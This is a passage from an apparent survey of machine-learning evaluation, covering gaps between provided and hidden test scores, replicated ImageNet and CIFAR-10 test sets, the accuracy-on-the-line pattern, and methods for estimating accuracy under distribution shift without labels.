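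The size of the gap depended heavily on what the hidden cases contained.

| How the provided cases relate to the hidden ones | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Drawn in the same way | 10.6 points |
| Supplied with their answers | 20.9 points |
| Different by design | 23.8 points |

The gap was 0.1 points on chess puzzles, where both sets were drawn the same way, and 67 points on detecting faults in machines unlike those in the provided data.

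Cole and colleagues warn that such a gap does not by itself prove *overfitting*, which means fitting the provided cases so closely that the work does badly elsewhere. The hidden cases may simply be harder, or the agent may have had answers to the provided ones. Deliberate shifts, differences in scoring and random variation between runs can also produce a gap. One remedy is to score a fixed reference solution on both sets:

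excess gap = (agent's provided score − agent's hidden score) − (reference's provided score − reference's hidden score)

A task about designing concrete buildings used the best-known designs as the reference. The agents' excess gap was 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of it came from building size, which counted for more in the hidden set, so even this corrected gap was not all overfitting.

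Scores on the provided cases were more useful for comparing models than for predicting hidden scores. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.96, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon was a clear exception. It had a gap of 35 points and ranked fifth on the provided cases but eighth on the hidden ones.

### Problems without a published answer

The answer to an open research problem cannot have leaked into a model's training data. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten research problems from their own unpublished work. OpenAI tried an unreleased model on them for a week and judged that five of its ten solutions were probably correct. Checking the solutions took specialists days, and other mathematicians soon questioned some that had looked credible at first.

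AI has since helped to solve a much more famous problem. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach until Claude got far ahead of him near the end, Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody had proved the conjecture before, so Claude could not have copied the proof from its training data, although the data would have contained many of the ideas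 behind the proof.

A success like this proves that a model, with some human guidance, can solve at least one problem that nobody had solved before, but it does not give a success rate. Suppose a laboratory tries 200 open problems, solves six and announces only those six. The success rate is 3%, but the public sees six successes and no failures. The announcements show only that the model's accuracy on this kind of problem, which ordinary tests lack, is above zero.

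Task selection can also make a model look worse. Cole and colleagues rejected tasks on which a leading agent's average score got two-thirds of the way from the starting point to the estimated best possible result. They kept 26 of the roughly 400 tasks that had passed automated checks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 earned the top score, 54.6%, on these tasks, which were chosen partly because agents struggled with them. Cole and colleagues say the score does not represent typical engineering work.

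A model that can prove a famous conjecture may still fail on an average unseen question that people would find easier, because difficulty for people is an unreliable guide to difficulty for a model. One network, for example, could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not a shorter command. The average question may also depend on a fact that appears in only a few training documents, or on a judgement that no computer can check.

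To estimate a success rate, evaluators have to choose problems at random from the kind they care about, fix the list before the model tries them, and count every failure. First Proof fixed its list in advance, but its problems were not a random sample of mathematical research. Even if they had been, five correct solutions out of ten would give a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 81% for the success rate.

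## New test sets for old models and the straight-line pattern, from 2019

The 2024 comparison of GSM8K with newly written maths problems followed a method from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images on which researchers had competed for almost ten years. Existing models' accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet images, but the models kept almost the same ranking. Researchers later used this pattern to predict accuracy in new settings.

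### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht and colleagues began with CIFAR-10 alone, in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). CIFAR-10's creators had documented their procedure well and taken the images from a larger collection, Tiny Images. The team selected 2,000 new images from the same collection and matched the original mix of search keywords within each class. Two graduate students on the team checked the new images, taking the role of the student labellers who had checked the originals.

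The candidate photographs for the new ImageNet test set came from Flickr and were uploaded in about the same years as the originals. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw grids of 48 images and picked those that showed a given class. The final set had 10,000 images, ten for each of 1,000 classes.

| Test | Model | Accuracy on old images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
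| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet | PNASNet, the best model | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, an early deep network | 56.5% | 44.0% |

By one measure, the drop on ImageNet cancelled out about five years of progress. Sampling error on 10,000 images is at most about ±1 point, so chance can't explain the drop. Yet AlexNet ranked 64th on both sets of images, and PNASNet fell only from first to third.

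### Overfitting to the test or a harder test

One suspected cause was repeated use of the same test set. Researchers who try many versions of a model and keep the one with the best test score are partly selecting for luck. Suppose someone builds 1,000 versions, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and tests them all on the same 1,000 items. Each score has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points, so if the versions make independent mistakes, the luckiest one will score about 93%. It would score about 90% on new items, so its original score was inflated even though none of the test items were in the training data.

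Recht and colleagues reasoned that if repeated selection on the old test images had inflated scores, newer models, which come from more rounds of selection, should lose the most on new images. In percentage points, they lost less. Each extra point on the old images went with 1.69 extra points on the new ones for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet. Newer models compare less well in relative terms, since the best CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the error rate of random features less than doubled. Higher scores on the old images still meant higher scores on the new ones, so most of the progress was real.

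This evidence doesn't rule out overfitting that affected every model about equally. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this, but they suggest that repeated testing may have done little harm because deep networks made many of the same mistakes on CIFAR-10. Choosing the best of several similar models leaves less room for a lucky score than choosing the best of 1,000 independent ones.

The other possible explanation was a small distribution shift. Recht and colleagues calculated each image's *selection frequency*, the share of workers who picked it as showing its class. They then built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of candidate images.

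| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the frequencies of the old images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Small choices in assembling the test therefore moved accuracy by 14 points, even though Recht and colleagues had checked the labels in all three versions. But the first row is puzzling, because the matched images should have been about as easy as the old ones, which had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

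Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found the explanation in the matching itself. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the measured frequency was a rough estimate of how often a large crowd would pick it. They compare the problem to matching coins from two piles, one of rigged coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If you toss each coin ten times, a few fair coins will land heads every time and wrongly appear to match the rigged ones.

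The Flickr candidates probably included many unclear images, whereas ImageNet's creators had already filtered theirs. A high measured frequency was therefore more likely to be due to luck for a candidate than for an ImageNet image with the same measurement. In Engstrom and colleagues' simplified version, matching with n workers per image produces a blend in which a share n/(n + 4) has the clarity of ImageNet images and the rest has the clarity of unfiltered candidates. With ten workers, the unfiltered share is 29%.

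When 40 new workers judged each image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After Engstrom and colleagues reweighted the new images to correct for this difference and the remaining noise, the drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 ± 1.0 points to 3.6 ± 1.5.

The remaining 3.6 points could come from overfitting, some other shift, or both, and their data can't separate the two. But most of the ImageNet drop came from harder images that the team included by accident. The same bias can affect any new test that evaluators match to an old one using a noisy measurement, such as difficulty ratings from a few people.

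### Fitting the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested whether the pattern extends beyond rebuilt test sets. They trained more than 3,000 models and compared each model's accuracy on held-out data from its training distribution with its accuracy on data from a different distribution. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other on probit scales, the points lay close to a straight line for many kinds of distribution shift.

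Let Φ(z) be the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. The *probit transform* Φ⁻¹ reverses this, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the value of z for which Φ(z) = p. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. The transform stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, where accuracies have little room to differ. The line is then

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v

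To use it, an evaluator takes four steps:

1. Score several existing models on a labelled test from the old distribution and on a labelled sample from the new one.
2. Apply the probit transform to all the scores.
3. Fit the slope u and the offset v, usually by least squares.
4. Score the new model on the old test only, read its transformed accuracy off the line, and convert the result back with Φ.

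For example, the transform turns AlexNet's ImageNet accuracies in the first table, 56.5% on the old images and 44.0% on the new ones, into 0.164 and −0.151. VGG-19's become 0.650 and 0.303. The line through these two points has a slope of 0.454/0.486 = 0.934 and an offset of −0.304. PNASNet's old accuracy of 82.9% becomes 0.950, so the line predicts 0.934 × 0.950 − 0.304 = 0.583, which converts back to an accuracy of 72.0%. Its measured accuracy on the new images was 72.2%. Without the transform, a line through the same two models would have predicted 70.7%.

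Miller and colleagues fitted lines to far more models. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in transformed new accuracy that the line explains.

| Old data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Recht and colleagues' new images | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet | Recht and colleagues' new images | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
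| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Satellite images from 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |

Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for shifts like these, the line predicts new accuracy to within one point for any model trained in the ordinary way on only the old data. This is much more precise than Ben-David and colleagues' upper limit on error, but it relies on an observed pattern that isn't guaranteed to hold.

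The method needs labels from the new setting to score the existing models, though not the new one, so it saves labelling only from the second round of testing onwards. The existing models also all answer the same new items. If that sample happens to be unusually hard, every point moves down together, and adding more models to the fit won't correct the error. A later method, agreement on the line, tries to do without the new labels.

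### Why a line appears

Recht and colleagues offer a simple explanation. Suppose that each image has a difficulty τ and each model has a skill s, and that the model gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the model's average accuracy is

accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

The probit of this accuracy is (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1), which rises linearly with s. Since each model has the same skill on both test sets, its transformed accuracy on one set is a linear function of its transformed accuracy on the other. Harder new images lower the line, and more varied ones make it flatter.

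The explanation depends on describing each model's skill with a single number. If one model is better on the old images and another is better on the new ones, a single number per model can't account for both results, and the points can lie anywhere on the plot.

Miller and colleagues prove a related result for simple classifiers that separate two bell-shaped clouds of data. The line appears if the shift moves the clouds in a random direction chosen independently of the models. With d measurements per input, departures from the line shrink in proportion to 1/√d, because a random direction in many dimensions is unlikely to change one model's accuracy much more than another's. The line can fail if someone chooses the shift to defeat particular models, or if some models were also trained on data resembling the new setting.

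Their theory also implies that adding random noise to images should disrupt the straight-line relationship unless the noise varies in the same pattern as the images. In their test on CIFAR-10, R² was 0.44 with ordinary noise and 0.93 with noise that matched the images' pattern.

### Shifts that break or reverse the line

In Camelyon17, part of a collection of real-world shifts called WILDS, a model decides whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour. The new images come from a hospital that was absent from the training data and that stained and photographed its tissue differently. Miller and colleagues found that accuracy on images from the training hospitals was almost useless for predicting accuracy at the new one. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. The spread remained after averaging each model's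 results over ten training runs.

Different training data can also put a model on another line. Miller and colleagues tested models that identify animals in photographs from camera traps, which animals trigger by passing. Models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained only on camera-trap images, and the fit for the second group was loose, with an R² of 0.54. A line fitted to a developer's earlier models may therefore predict a new model's performance poorly if the training data have changed, as they often do between versions of today's general models.

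A reversed line is worse for an evaluator, because the model with the best test score may be the worst choice. In 2023 Damien Teney and colleagues reported such inverse correlations on some real datasets. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identified one way to produce them. They used an existing set of satellite images whose designers had built in a link between region and correct label, corrupted labels with probability 0.5, and trained more than 400 models.

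Among models that had fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher accuracy on the old distribution tended to have lower accuracy on the new one. The correlation was positive with clean labels, and it was positive but weaker when training stopped before the models had memorized the wrong labels.

To memorize a wrong label, a model has to rely on details unrelated to the correct answer. Relying on them may do little harm on familiar data, but a shift in the data can change them. In a simpler simulation, more training data with noisy labels raised accuracy on the old data and lowered it on the new data. Few datasets have a label error rate near 50%, so the experiment shows that a reversal can happen, not that it is common.

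### Whether the benchmarks test the right shift

The straight-line pattern has also raised doubts about the benchmarks themselves. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with methods designed to help models cope with new settings. On seven datasets, carefully done ordinary training did as well as the best of those methods. Many of the methods try to stop a model from using *spurious correlations*, which are shortcuts that work in the training data but not everywhere. Either such shortcuts do little harm in practice, or the benchmarks don't contain the shifts that would reveal the harm.

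Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns to call any animal on green grass a cow, because its training images show cows on pasture and camels on sand. Suppose a rule based on the background is right for 95% of the old test images, while a rule based on the animal's shape is right for 85% of both old and new images. If the background rule is still right for 90% of the new images, it is more accurate on both sets, so higher old accuracy goes with higher new accuracy. If it is right for only 30% of them, the shape rule is more accurate on the new images despite its lower accuracy on the old ones.

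Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular benchmarks resemble the 90% case. They derive conditions under which a shift reliably reveals a model's use of shortcuts, and show that a strong positive correlation should not appear when those conditions hold. Since most benchmarks show one, they conclude that these benchmarks are unsuitable for judging methods that remove shortcuts. In a later version, they recommend looking for natural upheavals, such as a pandemic, that change which shortcuts work.

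The line can also hold for a whole test set while failing for most of the people in it. Suppose 77% of a hospital's patients belong to one group. Model A scores 78% on that group and 95% on the other patients, while model B scores 80% and 70%. Overall, A scores 82% and B scores 78%, so A looks better even though it does worse on the larger group.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups in existing benchmarks. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and used an optimisation method to find the subset of new examples on which accuracy had the lowest correlation with accuracy on the old data. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 on the full set but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images (77% of the total). The largest subset with a clearly negative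 correlation made up about 47% of a test set of toxic comments, but only 6% of a test set of object sketches.

A search for negative correlations could find some by chance, so the researchers chose each subset using some models and measured the correlation on others. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so general difficulty doesn't explain the negative correlations. It is harder to tell who belongs to the affected group. The X-ray subset had a higher share of patients with a certain category of pleural condition, but only 68% against 61%, and most of the other datasets have no such records.

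Salaudeen and colleagues tested general vision-language models without training them on these tasks, and the correlation on the selected subsets stayed positive, at 0.62 or higher. This doesn't prove that the models avoid shortcuts, because the old and new images may both have been unfamiliar to them, or both may have been in their training data. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the line "is often" a product of aggregation, but changed this to "can be" in the published version.

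Averages can mislead in tests of language models too. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) divided 19 multiple-choice tests into groups of questions on which a model behaved similarly, and measured how evenly it performed across the groups. On tests with uneven performance, removing questions from over-represented groups often changed the overall score significantly. The score changed significantly on PubMedQA, a medical test, but much less on BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions. They did not test whether the straight-line pattern holds within each group.

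Defenders of the line can accept much of this criticism. Miller and colleagues never claimed that every shift produces a line. They reported Camelyon17 as a counterexample, and they consider it an open question which shifts do produce one. A benchmark that is poor at exposing shortcuts can still be a fair sample of a real new setting, which is what an evaluator needs to estimate average accuracy there. According to Salaudeen and colleagues, some researchers, including Florian Wenzel and colleagues in 2022, go further and hold that a correlation is not spurious if it still helps on average in the new setting.

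Salaudeen and colleagues reply that a shortcut can help on average and still harm particular groups. Both sides can be right because they are asking about different quantities. The line for a whole population predicts its average performance, so an evaluator who cares about a particular group needs labelled examples from that group to find out whether it follows its own line.

### Testing in the setting itself

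Some researchers think evaluators should stop extrapolating from general benchmarks. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026), in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, argue that no test set can cover the variety of an open-ended task. In photographs from camera traps, for example, the distance, angle, background and other animals can combine in endless ways. They cite a network trained on more than 3 million such images from 18 studies across the United States. It was about 97% accurate within its training domain, but as low as 36% on other datasets from the same region.

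They conclude that, for now, the only true way to evaluate a model for a particular use is to test it on data from that use. They also want researchers to publish their test images and state the conditions under which a score should hold. Users could run a model on their own labelled images before adopting it, through online preview tools like those already on sites such as Hugging Face.

The article, published in *PLOS Biology*, is an argument supported by selected failures. It doesn't measure how often benchmarks mislead, and the 36% is the network's worst result. Its claim that most current measures of transferability are severely misleading is hard to reconcile with the shifts on which Miller and colleagues' lines fit almost perfectly. But Miller and colleagues could show that the lines fitted only because they had labelled data from each new setting. An evaluator without such data can't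 tell whether results at a new hospital will resemble those on the satellite images or those on Camelyon17.

Measuring a model's accuracy at the new site may not take many labels. A random sample of 200 labelled images from the site gives a margin of error of at most about ±7 points, enough to easily distinguish 36% from 97%. Scoring several existing models on the same sample also gives a first indication of whether their results follow a line. These results apply to the site when the images were taken, and a new season or a moved camera can change them.

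## Estimating accuracy from inputs without labels, from 2021

Labelling a new sample of images for every site and season is expensive, but the unlabelled images are collected anyway. Since 2021, researchers have tried to estimate a model's accuracy from unlabelled inputs alone, using the model's confidence or how often several models agree. Garg and colleagues proved that no such method can work for every distribution shift, so each one depends on an assumption about how confidence or agreement relates to accuracy.

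### Average confidence and its correction

A classifier gives each class a probability, and its *confidence* in an answer is the probability of the class it picks. The simplest estimate of its accuracy on n new inputs is the average of its confidences:

estimated accuracy = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)/n

This works if the model is calibrated on the new inputs, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Neural networks are often overconfident, and calibrating them on old data usually does not calibrate them for new data. The standard correction, *temperature scaling*, divides the network's raw scores by a constant, chosen on labelled validation data, before turning them into probabilities. In Garg and colleagues' tests on natural variants of ImageNet, temperature scaling reduced the average error of the estimate from 18.1 to 6.0 percentage points. For satellite images, the error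 was still 12.8 points, down from 33.5.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed the *difference of confidences* (DoC), which uses only the change in confidence:

estimated new accuracy = old accuracy − (old average confidence − new average confidence)

Suppose a model scores 90% on the validation data with an average confidence of 95%, and its average confidence on new inputs is 85%. The estimated accuracy on the new inputs is 90 − (95 − 85) = 80%. This assumes the model is overconfident by the same five points in both settings.

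Guillory and colleagues tested 12 types of network on six natural shifts from ImageNet, including sketches and video frames. Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an average error of 23 percentage points. Using average confidence as the estimate of accuracy reduced the error to 9.2 points, and using the difference of confidences (DoC) reduced it to 7.2. They reduced it to 5.0 by fitting a straight line between drops in confidence and drops in accuracy on artificially corrupted images, for which they had labels.

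Using that line assumes that natural shifts behave like artificial ones, which is not true for every measure. Fréchet distance, which compares the network's features for two sets of images, predicted accuracy as well as DoC did on new kinds of artificial corruption, with an error of 3.9 points. On natural shifts it did worse than plain average confidence. Even DoC was off by 39 points on ImageNet-A, a set of images chosen because a network misclassified them.

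### A threshold on confidence

Garg and colleagues' *average thresholded confidence* (ATC) uses confidence only to put the answers in order. It has three steps:

1. Measure the model's error rate on labelled validation items from the old distribution.
2. Choose a threshold so that the same share of validation items has a confidence below it.
3. Estimate accuracy on the new items as the share with a confidence above the threshold.

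The method assumes that the share of new items below the threshold equals the share the model gets wrong. The model can get some items below the threshold right, as long as it gets the same number above it wrong.

As an example, take a model that judges whether the person in a photograph has blond hair.

| Items | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Seven validation items the model got right | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74 |
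| Three validation items it got wrong | 0.92, 0.62, 0.54 |
| Ten new items without labels | 0.98, 0.93, 0.88, 0.83, 0.80, 0.76, 0.71, 0.63, 0.56, 0.52 |

The error rate is 30%, so three of the ten validation items must fall below the threshold. The lowest confidences are 0.54, 0.62 and 0.74, and the next is 0.81, so a threshold of 0.78 works. One right answer (0.74) is below it and one wrong answer (0.92) is above it, and these cancel out. Five of the ten new items are above 0.78, so the estimated accuracy is 50%. For the same items, average confidence gives 76% and DoC gives 70 − (83 − 76) = 63%.

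Now suppose that nearly all the blond people in the training photographs were women, and that the ten new photographs all show blond men. The model wrongly labels eight of them "not blond". Its confidences are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94, 0.93, 0.91, 0.89, 0.85 and 0.70. Nine are above the threshold, so ATC gives 90%, while average confidence gives 91% and DoC gives 78%. All three estimates are higher than the 70% measured on the validation items, but the true accuracy is 20%.

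The example is based on CelebA, a real dataset of faces. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on CelebA tend to confidently classify blond men as not blond, because they have learned a strong link between blond hair and being female.

Garg and colleagues compared the methods on many shifts after applying temperature scaling. The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points, for some of these shifts. In the agreement column, the estimate is the share of inputs on which two training runs give the same answer. In the last two rows, the model learned broad classes of animal from only some of the kinds in each class.

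| New data | Average confidence | DoC | Agreement of two runs | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural variants of ImageNet | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews by other writers | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Animals of the same kinds, in changed images | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Animals of new kinds | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

ATC had the lowest error in every row, but its error nearly tripled when the animals were of kinds absent from training.

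Garg and colleagues also proved that ATC is accurate in a simple artificial task where a model uses one dependable feature and one shortcut. The estimate stays accurate even if the shortcut becomes less reliable or starts to indicate the wrong answer, because whenever the shortcut misleads the model, the dependable feature conflicts with it and lowers the model's confidence. In the example with blond men, confidence stayed high, so the threshold could not separate the wrong answers from the right ones. Even in the artificial task, ATC overestimates accuracy if the clearest cases of the dependable feature disappear from the new data.

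### Agreement on the line

Even without labels, evaluators can measure how often two models agree. Earlier research found that on familiar inputs, two training runs of the same network disagree about as often as each is wrong, if the runs are jointly well calibrated. *Agreement on the line* uses agreement to estimate accuracy after a shift, when the two are no longer equal.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, plotted how often pairs of networks agreed on old data against how often they agreed on new data, using the same probit scale as Miller and colleagues' accuracy line. When the networks' accuracies lay close to a straight line, so did their rates of agreement, and the two lines had almost the same slope and intercept.

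| New data | Accuracy line: slope, offset, R² | Agreement line: slope, offset, R² |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt ImageNet test | 0.946, −0.309, 0.997 | 0.972, −0.274, 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 images with fog | 0.834, −0.228, 0.995 | 0.870, −0.239, 0.996 |
| Later satellite images | 0.952, −0.163, 0.998 | 0.954, −0.121, 0.995 |
| Tumour images from a new hospital | 0.373, 0.046, 0.263 | 0.381, 0.075, 0.226 |

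An evaluator can therefore fit the line to agreements, which require no new labels, and use it to convert a model's old accuracy into an estimate of its new accuracy. For PNASNet, whose old ImageNet accuracy is 0.950 on the probit scale, the agreement line gives 0.972 × 0.950 − 0.274 = 0.649, or 74.2%, which is two points above its measured accuracy on the new images. Baek and colleagues report average errors of 2 points or less on datasets where the pattern holds.

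The method assumes that a shift changes agreement the same way it changes accuracy. Baek and colleagues found this repeatedly for neural networks, even between networks of different designs, but saw no obvious reason for it. For other types of model, such as random forests, agreement often followed a line, but a different one from accuracy.

An evaluator can also use the fit of the agreement line to judge whether to trust the estimate, without labelling anything. For the tumour images, the agreements were as scattered as the accuracies, so the evaluator would know not to trust it. This check is less useful when all the networks have learned the same shortcut, because they may then agree on the same wrong answers.

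### An upper limit on error

An estimate that is accurate on average can still be far too high for a particular distribution shift. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, found that earlier methods usually overestimated accuracy, and that the overestimate grew as true accuracy fell. They proposed an upper limit on the error rate instead.

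Their method trains a second classifier, the *critic*, to agree with the model on old inputs and disagree with it as often as possible on new ones. If a simple critic can do both, then a labelling rule that fits the old data could make the model wrong on much of the new data. If no critic can, the model is probably still accurate. With n old inputs, m new inputs and a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, the limit is

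new error ≤ old error + (disagreement on new inputs − disagreement on old inputs) + √((n + 4m) ln(1/δ)/(2nm))

Suppose a model's error on old inputs is 10%, and its critic disagrees with it on 3% of 10,000 old inputs and 35% of 10,000 new ones. The first two terms give 10 + (35 − 3) = 42%. At 99% confidence, the last term adds 3.4 points, so the model's accuracy on new inputs is at least about 55%.

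The formula comes from treating the correct answers as another critic. A model's error rate is its rate of disagreement with the correct answers, so its error on new inputs equals its error on old inputs plus the increase in that disagreement. The limit holds if the model's disagreement with the trained critic increases by at least as much, apart from sampling error. This limit is much tighter than Ben-David and colleagues' bound because it fixes the model under study and looks for the worst critic, whereas their bound considers the worst pair of models in a class.

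The method therefore assumes that training finds a critic at least as unfavourable to the model as the true labels are. Rosenfeld and Garg restrict the search to linear classifiers that use the network's internal features or raw output scores. In Ben-David and colleagues' example with odd and even numbers, a simple cut-off can't agree with the model on the odd numbers and disagree on the even ones. The limit would therefore be close to zero even in world B, where the model gets every new input wrong.

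*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025), short for overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy, refines the original method for cases where some new inputs resemble old ones. The original method trains the critic both to agree and to disagree with the model on such inputs, which tends to make the critic too pessimistic. ODD trains another classifier to tell new inputs from old, and gives each new input less weight in the disagreement the more it looks like an old one. This adds the assumption that where the two sets overlap, the model makes no more errors on new inputs than on old ones.

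Mishra and Liu compared the methods mostly on image datasets. The middle column of the table gives the share of cases in which the method did not overestimate accuracy.

| Method | Average error | Did not overestimate | Average overestimate when it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 points | 10% | 11.9 points |
| DoC | 10.5 points | 16% | 12.3 points |
| ATC | 6.6 points | 29% | 8.2 points |
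| Rosenfeld and Garg's limit | 15.3 points | 99% | 1.7 points |
| ODD | 11.9 points | 93% | 2.9 points |

ATC was closest on average but too optimistic in 71% of cases. The two limits rarely overestimated accuracy, and then only slightly. Mishra and Liu set δ to 1%, but ODD's limit failed in about 7% of cases, so its extra assumption does not always hold. These figures exclude networks trained to make old and new inputs look alike internally. For those, both limits failed in about a quarter of cases, probably because such training can remove the information a critic needs.

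### Ranking models on 29 datasets

Most early tests used artificial corruptions such as blur and noise. ODP-Bench, published in October 2025, compares ten methods on 29 datasets with many kinds of shift, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it measures the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies, where 1 means both put the models in the same order and −1 means the orders are reversed.

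| New data | ATC | DoC | Agreement on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet test | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Later satellite images | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Tumour images from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 |
| Blond men in CelebA | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.53 |

Yu and colleagues count a method as effective if its correlation is above 0.7. Agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, ATC on 19 and DoC on 5. DoC may do badly partly because its score, as Yu and colleagues describe it, is only the change in confidence and leaves out the model's old accuracy. No method was effective on CelebA or on either of two sets of camera-trap photographs.

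In the last two rows, each model is tested on the group where its shortcuts are known to do the most harm. To check whether the shortcuts caused the poor results, Yu and colleagues split another dataset by category, which creates small groups without a strong shortcut. The methods ranked models about as well on those groups as on whole datasets.

They also tested whether agreement needs calibration, as the earlier theory had suggested. Models were much less well calibrated on microscope images of cells from new laboratory batches than on artistic versions of ImageNet images. Yet agreement ranked the models better on the cell images, with a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.93 on the artistic images. This shows that agreement can rank models well without calibration. It doesn't show that agreement estimates their accuracy correctly, because a method that overestimated every model's accuracy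 by 20 points would still have a rank correlation of 1.

Confidence can also mislead when a model confidently puts most new inputs into just a few classes. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, therefore favour the nuclear norm, a number computed from all the predicted probabilities that is high when predictions are both confident and spread across the classes. Using it this way assumes that the true classes are reasonably balanced. The nuclear norm was the most reliable measure in their tests, but in ODP-Bench it was effective on only seven datasets.

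### Medical images and rare classes

Accuracy can be a poor measure when one class is rare. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that predicts that no one has it is 98% accurate. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, October 2026) presented MOVAL, a tool that also estimates other measures, such as *sensitivity*, the share of cases in a class that the model correctly identifies. It sets a separate threshold or correction for each class the model predicts, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones.

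The study covers six tasks, most of them medical, and 6,572 test settings. On the three classification tasks, separate thresholds reduced ATC's average error from 4.4 to 3.5 points. MOVAL's full version, which averages several methods, had an error of 3.1 points for accuracy, against 4.9 for the best existing method. For sensitivity, its error was still 15.8 points. Of the 197 shifts in these tasks, 190 were artificial. The seven real ones were collections of skin images from other institutions.

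MOVAL assumes that the relationship between confidence and correctness within each class is the same in the new data as in the validation data. This is most plausible when a new scanner changes the images but the patients and the meaning of the labels stay the same. In a harder test, the new data contained only the two rarest of ten classes. Class-specific corrections reduced the average error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large for most purposes. Li and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample from the new setting when the shift may be severe.

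### A second, broader model

All these methods use only the model under study or others like it, so shared mistakes can mislead them. In June 2026, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, brought in a second model with much broader training. Their method, FRAP, uses CLIP, a general model trained on pairs of images and text. It works in four steps:

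1. Rescale CLIP's probabilities so that they are as close as possible to those of the model under study.
2. Mix the two sets of probabilities for each input, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident.
3. Score each input by how well the first model's probabilities match the mixture.
4. Set a threshold on these scores with labelled validation data, as in ATC.

FRAP assumes that the mixture is a good enough substitute for the correct answers. Its average error over 18 groups of test data was 6.5 points, compared with 6.7 for the best earlier method and about 8.5 for ATC. FRAP was the most accurate method on 6 of the 18 groups.

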